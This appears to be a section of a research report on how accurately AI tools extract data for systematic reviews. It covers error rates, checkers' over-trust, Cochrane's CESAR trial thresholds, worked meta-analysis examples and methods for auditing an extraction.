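ChatGPT met the threshold for a second reviewer, but Jensen and colleagues did not test it in that role by having someone reconcile its answers with one person's extraction and counting the remaining errors. They describe its 5.2% error rate as "mere" compared with published human rates of 17.7% for one extractor and 14.5% for two. However, the human rates come from another study, and the 5.2% excludes incomplete and missing answers, which bring the total to 7.6%.

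Helms Andersen, Marcussen and colleagues, in *Using Artificial Intelligence Tools as Second Reviewers for Data Extraction*, propose that one person and one AI tool extract the data separately. A second person then compares and reconciles the results, without having to extract everything again. In their own test of Elicit and ChatGPT, they found seven fabrications, 4% of the extracted data.

### What a checker catches and misses

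Many systems show a quotation from the paper beside each extracted value. How much this helps depends on the error, as the metformin abstract shows.

| Error in the extraction | What the checker sees | What it takes to notice |
|---|---|---|
| The 24-week fall is 4.1 | "the falls were 1.4 (SD 0.9)" | Comparing two numbers |
| A p-value that the paper does not contain | No quotation, or one without a p-value | Noticing that the support is missing |
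| The 24-week fall of 1.4 appears as the 12-week result | "the falls were 1.4 (SD 0.9)" | Finding the passage and reading the words before it |
| Withdrawals are "not reported" | An empty field | Searching the whole paper |

A quotation from the paper makes a wrong value easy to catch, but it can make a misattributed value look well supported because the number matches the quotation. When the model omits an item, the checker has nothing to compare. Confirming that the paper lacks the item can take as long as extracting it, so a checker who wants to save time has an incentive to skip this check.

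If a model's output for 1,000 fields contains 40 wrong values and 60 omissions, and a checker catches 90% of the wrong values but only 30% of the omissions, 4 wrong values and 42 omissions remain. The error rate falls from 10% to 4.6%, and about nine in ten of the remaining errors are omissions. Missed items were the most frequent error in both of Gartlehner and colleagues' groups, so human extractors working without AI also tend to miss items.

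Some of the errors checkers correct are serious. *ReviewPilot* (2026), which describes a system for screening and extraction, reports that checks against the sources restored participant counts and removed labels that the papers did not support.

Independent extraction catches omissions better than verification does, because a person who has already found the withdrawals will notice that the model left the field blank. If the person is wrong on 10% of fields and the model on 7.6%, with independent errors, their answers will differ on about 17% of fields, and both will be wrong on only 0.8%. However, someone still has to extract every field by hand. A team could limit this to the outcome data, for which Cochrane requires two extractors, and have a checker verify the rest. The team could also require the checker to record where in the paper they looked for any field the model left blank.

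### Over-trust

Checkers may also accept wrong answers that they could have caught, because the model is usually right. *Faster yet Reliable Systematic Reviews with AI* (Tahmasebi, Eisele-Metzger and Gartlehner, 2026) gives the example of someone who asks a chatbot about an irregular mole and accepts its reassurance because its last ten answers were good. A reviewer who has just approved 50 correct values may be similarly inclined to trust the next one.

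No published experiment appears to have measured over-trust in data extraction directly. The closest evidence comes from annotation, where two of the three curators in the Argo study mostly accepted the software's suggestions and then agreed with each other far more than with the third.

A pilot study in *A foundation model for human-AI collaboration in medical literature mining* offers weaker evidence. Two medical researchers each did 360 extraction tasks, half of them with answers from a model called LEADS. They were 85% accurate with the model and 80% without it, and the average time per task fell from 114 to 83 seconds. Each condition had 360 tasks, so the difference in accuracy is about 18 tasks and could be due to chance. The researchers reported that the model's answers needed verification but helped them find the right place in the paper. Some of the 15% of tasks they got wrong with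 the model's help could be LEADS errors that they accepted, but the published averages do not separate those from their own mistakes.

The 2026 protocol describes a planned test in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 receives a mixture of its own correct and incorrect extractions, with errors of every severity, and researchers record which ones it corrects. A similar test could measure over-trust in human checkers. If they received the same mixture without knowing how many errors it contained, the share of errors they missed would show how well they check. Comparing that share with the share they missed when they thought a colleague had done the extraction would show whether they trust a model too much or too little.

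In that protocol's main comparison, one team will use Claude and a human verifier to extract 70 data elements from each of 100 children's trials, and the other will use two people. A blinded adjudicator will check only the elements on which the teams differ, so if the verifier accepts one of Claude's errors and the human team makes the same mistake, the error will not count against either team. *A Practical Guide to Evidence Synthesis* warns that omitted and fabricated values can enter a meta-analysis's pooled results undetected, and an adjudicator who checks only disagreements would not find them all.

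### Cochrane's platform trial

Cochrane has designed a larger test, the Cochrane Evaluation of (Semi-)Automated Review Methods (CESAR). According to slides published by the National Academies, it compares human-only work with semi-automated and fully automated methods in ongoing updates of Cochrane reviews. Cochrane plans to include about 15 updates.

*Cochrane Evaluation of (Semi-) Automated Review Methods (CESAR)* is the protocol for a study modelled on adaptive platform trials, which test several treatments against one shared control group. Here the treatments are AI tools, and the control is the standard human process for screening titles and abstracts, screening full papers, and extracting data. After interim analyses, the researchers can drop a tool that performs badly and add another without starting again. A trial of a single tool could easily finish after that tool had become obsolete,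 as happened with the Claude versions in the *Annals* study.

An advisory group ranked seven shortlisted tools, and Cochrane chose the top two to start with. The others are queued in case the first two do not meet the set standards. Cochrane preferred tools that handle both screening and extraction, so that its authors would not have to learn several new programs.

The researchers will measure accuracy, time, usability, the impact of errors and how stable each tool's answers are. Measuring the impact of errors could add information missing from otto-SR's accuracy figures, which count all errors equally. However, an update starts with the review question and the required data already settled, so a tool that does well on updates could do worse on a new review, where the team is still deciding both.

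CESAR does not appear to have published results yet, and Cochrane is cautious in the meantime. Its head of editorial policy and research integrity, Ella Flemyng, told The New Republic for *How AI Is Reshaping Science’s Most Trusted Tool* that there is no evidence base "for a blanket roll-out" of any of these tools. In November 2025, Cochrane and three other review organisations published a position statement that holds reviewers responsible for the final output. Flemyng advises reviewers to validate a tool within the specific review before using it.

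## When an error rate is too high

Cochrane expects reviewers to show that an AI tool won't compromise their review. However, Flemyng (2026) writes in *What factors should you consider when deciding whether to use AI tools* that there is no agreement on what level of performance or confidence would be "good enough".

The harm from extraction errors depends on how people use the data, the kind of error and whether errors occur at random, so no single error rate could separate usable from unusable data. The following invented cases cover four common uses.

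### Whole records

Suppose a database holds 20 fields on each study, and each field is right 95% of the time. If errors are independent, the chance that a whole record is right is

0.95²⁰ = 0.36

Almost two-thirds of the records therefore contain an error. For 95% of records to be error-free, each field would have to be 99.7% accurate.

Errors often cluster, because one badly scanned paper can cause errors in many fields. At 95% accuracy, a 20-field record contains one error on average, but the share of error-free records depends on how the errors are distributed.

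| How the errors fall | Records entirely right |
|---|---|
| Exactly one in every record | 0% |
| Independently | 36% |
| Ten in every tenth record, none elsewhere | 90% |

In the last row, a team that found the bad papers and extracted them again by hand could remove every error.

In all three rows, someone who looks up a single field gets an error 5% of the time. A pharmacologist who needs the drug, dose, route, species and half-life all to be correct would get at least one error 23% of the time if errors were independent.

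### Pooled results

Suppose five trials of 100 people each report the mean fall in blood pressure after a treatment. The means are 2, 2, 2, 2 and 7 mmHg, and every trial has a standard deviation of 10 mmHg. The simplest kind of meta-analysis, a fixed-effect model, gives each trial a weight that depends on its standard error:

Weight = 1 / SE² = n / SD²

Pooled mean = sum of (weight × mean) / sum of weights

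Each standard error is 10 / √100 = 1, so all five trials have a weight of 1 and the pooled mean is 3. Suppose an extractor enters the fifth trial's standard error, 1, as its standard deviation. The software calculates a standard error of 0.1 and a weight of 100, so the fifth trial receives 96% of the total weight.

| Data | Pooled mean | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3 | 2.1 to 3.9 |
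| Standard error of the fifth trial entered as its standard deviation | 6.8 | 6.6 to 7.0 |
| One of the trials with a mean of 2 missing | 3.25 | 2.3 to 4.2 |

The data set has 15 values: a mean, a standard deviation and a sample size for each of five trials. One wrong standard deviation leaves it 93% accurate, while a missing trial leaves it only 80% complete. But the wrong standard deviation gives a much worse answer than the missing trial does, with a narrow interval that makes the answer look certain.

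How much an extraction error matters also depends on the statistical model. A random-effects model allows the true effect to differ between trials, which makes their weights more even. With the common DerSimonian–Laird version, the wrong standard deviation moves the pooled mean only from 3 to 3.07, but it widens the confidence interval from (1.0, 5.0) to (−0.04, 6.2), so the result is no longer significant.

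People also confuse standard deviations with standard errors. Mathes and colleagues report that about 23% of the errors Jones and colleagues found in Cochrane reviews were misinterpretations, a category that includes this mistake. A program can easily catch this confusion by flagging a standard deviation that is a tenth the size of all the others, so a team can tolerate more of these errors in raw output than of errors that look plausible.

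### Counts across a literature

Suppose a researcher wants to know what share of papers have some feature, such as a published protocol, and the true share is 10%. The extraction has 90% recall and 95% specificity, which is the share of papers without the feature that it correctly leaves unflagged. The share of papers flagged is

Share flagged = recall × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

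= 0.90 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.135

The extraction classifies 94.5% of the papers correctly, but it overestimates the share of papers with the feature by a third, and one in three of the papers it flags does not have the feature. The size and direction of this bias depend on how common the feature is.

| True share | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| 1% | 5.9% |
| 10% | 13.5% |
| 33% | 33% |
| 50% | 47.5% |

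If the feature rose from 1% to 10% of papers, the extracted percentage would only slightly more than double. Adding papers would make this wrong estimate more precise without correcting it.

A researcher who knows the recall and specificity can correct the count by solving the formula for the true share:

True share = (share flagged + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

For the example this gives 0.085 / 0.85, or 10%. The correction works well only if the extraction is fairly accurate. Otherwise, a small error in measuring the model's accuracy can cause a large error in the corrected count. In the test by Queen and colleagues, GPT-4o marked 66% of cases as meeting a ClinGen criterion, while the curators marked 43%. With the model's recall of 80% and specificity of 44%, the formula gives 42%. If someone had measured the specificity as 40%, the formula would give 30%.

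### Chains of relations

When a program joins records into a chain, as in the example of sildenafil, ADIPOQ and myocardial ischaemia, the chain is sound only if every link is correct. If errors are independent, the chance that a chain is sound is the product of the chances that each link is correct. With links that are each 90% likely to be correct, a chain of two is sound 81% of the time and a chain of five 59%. At the precision of 0.42 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached on gene–disease relations, a chain of two would be sound 18% of the time.

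One error can also affect many chains. If a program wrongly links a drug to a gene with 30 recorded effects, it creates 30 false chains. Mapping a gene name to the wrong identifier is worse, because it affects every chain that passes through the gene. The number of chains supporting a proposed treatment is therefore a poor measure of the evidence for it.

Even a low rate of sound chains may be acceptable if laboratories test the proposals before anyone acts on them. A list in which one candidate in five is right could be valuable to a team that can test all five. The same list would be unacceptable in a database that doctors consult directly. In a database that warns of dangerous drug combinations, omissions could be worse than false links, because a pharmacist may take a missing warning to mean the combination is safe.

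### What errors have done to published reviews

Replications of published reviews show how much errors matter in practice. Hamilton and colleagues repeated the main meta-analyses of ten reviews. They called a result "not fully replicable" if the pooled estimate or the width of its confidence interval differed from the original by more than 10%, and "meaningfully different" if the direction or statistical significance changed.

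On the first attempt, eight of the ten meta-analyses could not be fully replicated, and one gave a meaningfully different result because of a mistaken decision about whether to include a study. After the team had seen the original results and corrected its own mistakes, five still could not be fully replicated, and none gave a meaningfully different result.

Ten meta-analyses are too few for a precise estimate. The confidence interval for five out of ten is 24% to 76%, and for zero out of ten it is 0% to 28%. The reviews were also unusually well reported, because Hamilton and colleagues needed full details to repeat them. Some results were fragile. Removing some poorly estimated values from one meta-analysis made its result lose significance, and adding an estimated value to another changed the direction of its result.

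An earlier study by Ford and colleagues, which Hamilton and colleagues summarise, found more reversals. It rechecked 16 meta-analyses of drugs for irritable bowel syndrome and found that they had missed 22 eligible trials, included 35 ineligible ones and made 80 extraction errors. Hamilton and colleagues applied their own definitions to this study and two others.

| Study | Estimate or interval changed by more than 10% | Direction or significance changed |
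|---|---|---|
| Hamilton and colleagues, after corrections | 50% | 0% |
| Ford and colleagues | 31% | 25% |
| Carroll and colleagues | 50% | 0% |
| Xu and colleagues | 42% | Under 10% |

The 25% is four of the 16 meta-analyses. It cannot be blamed on extraction alone, because choosing the wrong trials can change a result even if every number is right. (The changed conclusions in otto-SR's repeats of Cochrane reviews have the same weakness.)

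Studies of extraction alone have found mixed effects of errors on results. According to Mathes and colleagues, Jones and colleagues found that every data-handling error changed a pooled result but none changed a review's conclusions. In Gøtzsche and colleagues' study, ten meta-analyses had at least one trial with an error, and seven of those had pooled estimates off by more than 0.1 standard deviations. Carroll and colleagues compared three hip-replacement reviews and found that their results differed little. The largest gap in a pooled relative risk was 0.87 against 0.80.

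How much error it takes to change whether a result is significant depends largely on how far the result is from the significance threshold. An estimate of 0.40 with a standard error of 0.20 is just significant, and an error that lowers it to 0.38 makes it non-significant. If the standard error were 0.10, the estimate could fall by half and still be significant.

The replications show that human extraction errors usually don't change a review's conclusions. They are weaker evidence about the effect of leaving out a large share of the outcome values, as Gemini 1.5 Pro did in Oami and colleagues' test, because the reviewers' errors were mostly wrong numbers in otherwise complete data.

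### Omissions that favour one result

Random omissions make a review less precise without biasing its result, but omissions that depend on what a study found can bias it. *Will generative AI help solve systematic literature reviews?* (2026) reports that AI extraction was less complete for studies with non-significant findings, several subgroups or a high density of data. The two-year programme it describes compared AI output with 51,352 data points extracted by people. Median completeness was 92% (range 85% to 98%), and the median accuracy of the extracted values was 100%, so nearly all the errors were omissions.

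Suppose ten trials of equal size tested a drug. Four found that a symptom score fell by 5 points and six found no change, so the average fall is 2 points.

| Trials in the extraction | Average fall |
|---|---|
| All ten | 2 |
| Eight, with two missing at random | 1.25 to 2.5, and 2 on average |
| Eight, with two of the "no change" trials missing | 2.5 |

Both incomplete data sets are missing 20% of the data. With 100 trials, random omissions would nearly cancel out, but the same number of selective omissions would still make the drug look 25% more effective than it was.

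Part of the cause may be how researchers report their results. Mathes and colleagues note that some papers state only whether a result was statistically significant, without the effect or its confidence interval, which can lead to omissions. A careful reviewer who reads "the groups did not differ" knows that a result exists and can ask the investigators for it. If a model leaves the field empty, the reviewer may never learn that the trial measured the outcome. Journals are also less likely to publish non-significant findings, so these omissions would add to publication bias.

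Missing counts of side effects can mislead in a similar way. If someone treats the empty field as zero, as reviewers did in 221 of the entries that Xu and colleagues checked, the drug will look safer than it is.

An extraction that is 92% complete could be harmless or seriously biased, depending on which results it omits. A team can check for bias by comparing the omission rates for significant and non-significant results.

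### Limits and rules proposed so far

Li and colleagues sort data items into three tiers by how hard they are to extract and how much harm an error could do.

| Tier | Data | Performance in their tests | What people should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Study information, such as location and participants | Recall 72% to 85%, precision 78% to 98% | Glance at flagged items |
| 2 | Quality assessments | Recall 70% to 78% | Review the model's judgements |
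| 3 | Statistical results | Recall about 76%, precision 81% to 92% | Check the main effect estimates against the source and confirm each value |

The percentages are the models' results, not minimum acceptable scores. Recall is similar in all three tiers, so the ranking depends mainly on the harm that errors would do. Glancing at flagged items, as advised for tier 1, cannot reveal items the models missed, which made up most of the errors in the study. Tier 1 also includes participants' characteristics, although reviewers need them to judge which patients a result applies to.

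The main guidance for reviewers is Responsible use of AI in Evidence Synthesis (RAISE), which Cochrane endorses. According to slides published by the National Academies, the founding team included more than 30 people from review organisations worldwide, and the first version appeared in September 2024. The third RAISE paper, which Cochrane quotes in its 2026 announcement of the tools for its platform study, sorts uses of AI into five categories.

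| Category | Condition |
|---|---|
| Acceptable for use | Reviewers may use the output directly if they account for its limitations |
| Human verification required | Typically, a person reads all of the output and corrects it where necessary |
| Validation within the review required | Reviewers test the tool in their own review and find it adequate, for example comparable to people |
| Exploratory and supplementary use | The output is only a starting point or an addition to established methods |
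| Not acceptable for use | Reviewers should not rely on the output |

None of the categories has a numerical threshold. "Comparable to people" is also a loose standard, because published human error rates vary widely with the unit being counted and the definition of an error. Flemyng writes that the current recommendation for every tool based on a large language model is to "proceed with mitigations", which means checking the output or validating the tool within the review.

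Cochrane has numerical limits for its platform study, CESAR, which began with two commercial tools, Laser AI and Nested Knowledge. Flemyng lists the two limits for data extraction, and the researchers will stop using a tool that crosses either one for a given measure.

| Measure | Stop if the estimate is | Stop if the best case within the 95% confidence interval is |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | Below 92% | Below 97% |
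| Major errors | Above 3% | Above 2% |

Flemyng's table applies the second limit to the upper end of the confidence interval for both measures. That makes sense for recall, but for major errors the upper end is the worst case, so a tool with 1% major errors would fail if its interval reached 2.5%. Flemyng explains the limit as a test of whether even the most optimistic estimate falls short, so Cochrane probably intends the lower end for major errors.

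These limits are stricter than current practice. In the *Annals* study of six real reviews, recall was 86.5% for people alone and 89.4% for Claude with a human checker. Both would have failed the 92% limit, although their rates of major errors were below 3%. The studies may count errors differently, but a tool could fail CESAR's test while doing better than the people it would replace.

Cochrane based the limits partly on a survey of people interested in AI for evidence synthesis. Flemyng (2025), in *Understanding expectations for evidence synthesis when using AI*, reports 92 responses and an expected accuracy of 95% for data extraction. Respondents supported using AI as long as errors did not affect a review's findings. These two answers are hard to reconcile, because errors at 95% accuracy may or may not change the findings. Some respondents were also confused about what precision and recall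 mean.

*Position Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Use in Evidence Synthesis* (Flemyng, Noel‐Storr and colleagues, 2025), issued jointly by Cochrane and three other organisations, does not set a maximum error rate. Reviewers may use AI if they can show that it will not compromise the rigour or integrity of the review, and they must report its use and keep people in charge.

Cochrane's group for rapid reviews, which use shortened methods to save time, tells reviewers not to automate any step fully and to verify all AI output (Gartlehner, Nussbaumer‐Streit and colleagues, 2025, *Responsible Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Rapid Reviews*). It encourages them to use AI as a second check on work that only one person has done. It supports this by claiming that up to 50% of the data elements people extract contain errors, but the 50% in Mathes and colleagues, one of the works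 it cites, is a share of reviews rather than of data elements.

The bodies that assess treatments for public health systems are at least as cautious. In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) evaluates evidence that drug companies and others submit. NICE's *Our position on the use of AI in evidence generation and reporting* allows AI only where it has demonstrable value and adds to human involvement rather than replacing it. Companies must validate the AI methods they use, declare them and remain accountable for the content. The statement does not specify an acceptable error rate.

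NICE (2024) last reviewed this position on 15 August 2024. A later NICE report on generative AI contains early principles of best practice, which NICE plans to add to the statement. NICE also warns that listing a possible use of AI in its notes on systematic reviews does not mean endorsing it.

Canada's Drug Agency's *Position Statement on the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) draws on the NICE statement. In July 2026 the agency added guidance on extracting data from unstructured health data, such as patient records. According to the law firm Smart & Biggar, the guidance recommends that AI not yet replace established methods that give reliable results. Becaris Publishing, a publisher of health research, reports that it also covers validation and the potential impact of extraction errors. Data extracted from papers are easier to check, because anyone with access to a paper can compare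 an extracted number with the source, while outsiders usually cannot check patient records.

CESAR's limits are therefore the most concrete numbers available, but they are rules for running one study. A review team still has to choose its own limit, and Flemyng advises doing so before seeing how the tool performs.

### Auditing an extraction

To find out whether an extraction meets a limit, a team can check a random sample of values against the papers. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of finding no errors in *n* independent checks is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

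(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 / n

Under the rule of three, a team that finds no errors in 300 checks can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. If the sample contains errors, the upper bound is higher.

| Errors found in 300 checks | Highest plausible error rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 1.6% |
| 2 | 2.1% |
| 3 | 2.6% |
| 5 | 3.5% |

The smallest sample that can confirm an error rate below 1% will often fail to do so, even when the true rate is below 1%. If the true rate is 0.5%, a sample of 300 values has only a 22% chance of containing no errors. To have an 80% chance of confirming that the rate is below 1%, a team would have to check about 2,000 values.

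The values should also come from many papers. Errors tend to cluster within papers, so 30 values from each of ten papers provide less information than one value from each of 300 papers. If the correlation between errors in the same paper is 0.1, the 300 values from the ten papers provide only as much information as about 77 independent values, and finding no errors among them would rule out only error rates above about 4%.

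A single overall sample can hide a high error rate in the most important fields. Suppose an extraction contains 9,000 descriptive values with an error rate of 0.5% and 1,000 outcome numbers with an error rate of 15%. The overall rate is about 2%, which would meet a limit of 3%, and a random sample of 300 would contain only about 30 outcome numbers. The team should draw a separate sample for each group of fields and set a limit for each. If only the outcome numbers fail, people can check all 1,000 of them without checking every descriptive value.

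Omissions need a different audit because a sample of extracted values can't include missing ones. An extraction could pass with perfect accuracy and still lack a third of the data. For a form with fixed fields, the team can include empty fields in the sample and search the papers for values that belong there. For relations or adverse events, where nobody knows in advance how many items a paper contains, an auditor has to read whole papers and list the items without seeing the model's output. If the auditor finds 300 items in papers from across the review and the extraction contains all of them, the omission rate is probably below about 1%.

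The auditor can then split the items by type of finding. If the extraction contains 98 of 100 significant results but only 85 of 100 non-significant ones, the omissions are selective, which is a concern even if the overall error rate is low.

Auditors also make mistakes. The extractors in Xu and colleagues' study had error rates between 0.5% and 5.4%, so one person's audit can't reliably test a limit of 1%. A second person should recheck every value on which the auditor and the model differ, and some of those on which they agree. The audit's results apply only to the model, prompt and kind of paper that the team audited.

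### The case against prompted output

The argument that prompted models' output is unfit for rigorous use has four premises: rigorous work needs data that are nearly free of errors, prompted models make too many errors, those errors are worse than human ones because they tend to go in one direction, and people cannot remove them without repeating the extraction.

Published reviews have not met the standard in the first premise. About 17% of the trial entries that Xu and colleagues checked did not match their sources, and the conclusions of most reviews seem to hold despite such errors. But some conclusions did change in these studies, and one wrong standard deviation can change a pooled result. The premise is therefore sound for the values that determine a conclusion, but too strict for fields such as a trial's location.

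Whether prompted models make too many errors depends on the task. GPT-5.5 was about 96% accurate on a short form about calcium binding, whereas the best system for complete binding records had an F1 of 0.32. Most of the tests used models that were old by December 2026. There is good evidence that prompted models make too many errors when they extract relations between entities or records with many linked fields. For trial data, there is too little evidence on the newest models to tell.

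The third premise is plausible but unproven. It relies on models extracting non-significant findings less completely and tending to record vague evidence as a definite effect. One objection is that a repeated mistake is easier to fix than many scattered ones, because a team can correct the prompt once and rerun the extraction. But the team has to notice the mistake first, and comparing several models will not expose one that they share. Human extractors may also overlook non-significant results, and there is little evidence on whether they do so less often than models.

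The evidence is strongest against the fourth premise. In the *Annals* study, having a person check Claude's output saved time and left slightly fewer errors than human extraction. Times Higher Education's *AI could speed up literature reviews from 'weeks to hours'* (2026) covers a paper in which researchers from Oxford and Imperial College London estimate that AI could make literature reviews nearly twenty times faster, though they still call for human oversight. The premise holds better for omissions, because a checker who has to search the whole paper for missing items saves little time.

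The error rate is too high to use a model's output unchecked when a single wrong item can do harm, as with outcome numbers in a meta-analysis or facts in a curated database. This objection does not apply to checked output, which in the *Annals* study was about as good as the human process it would replace. It also does not apply when someone tests each item before relying on it, as in finding relevant papers or proposing drug targets for laboratory work.
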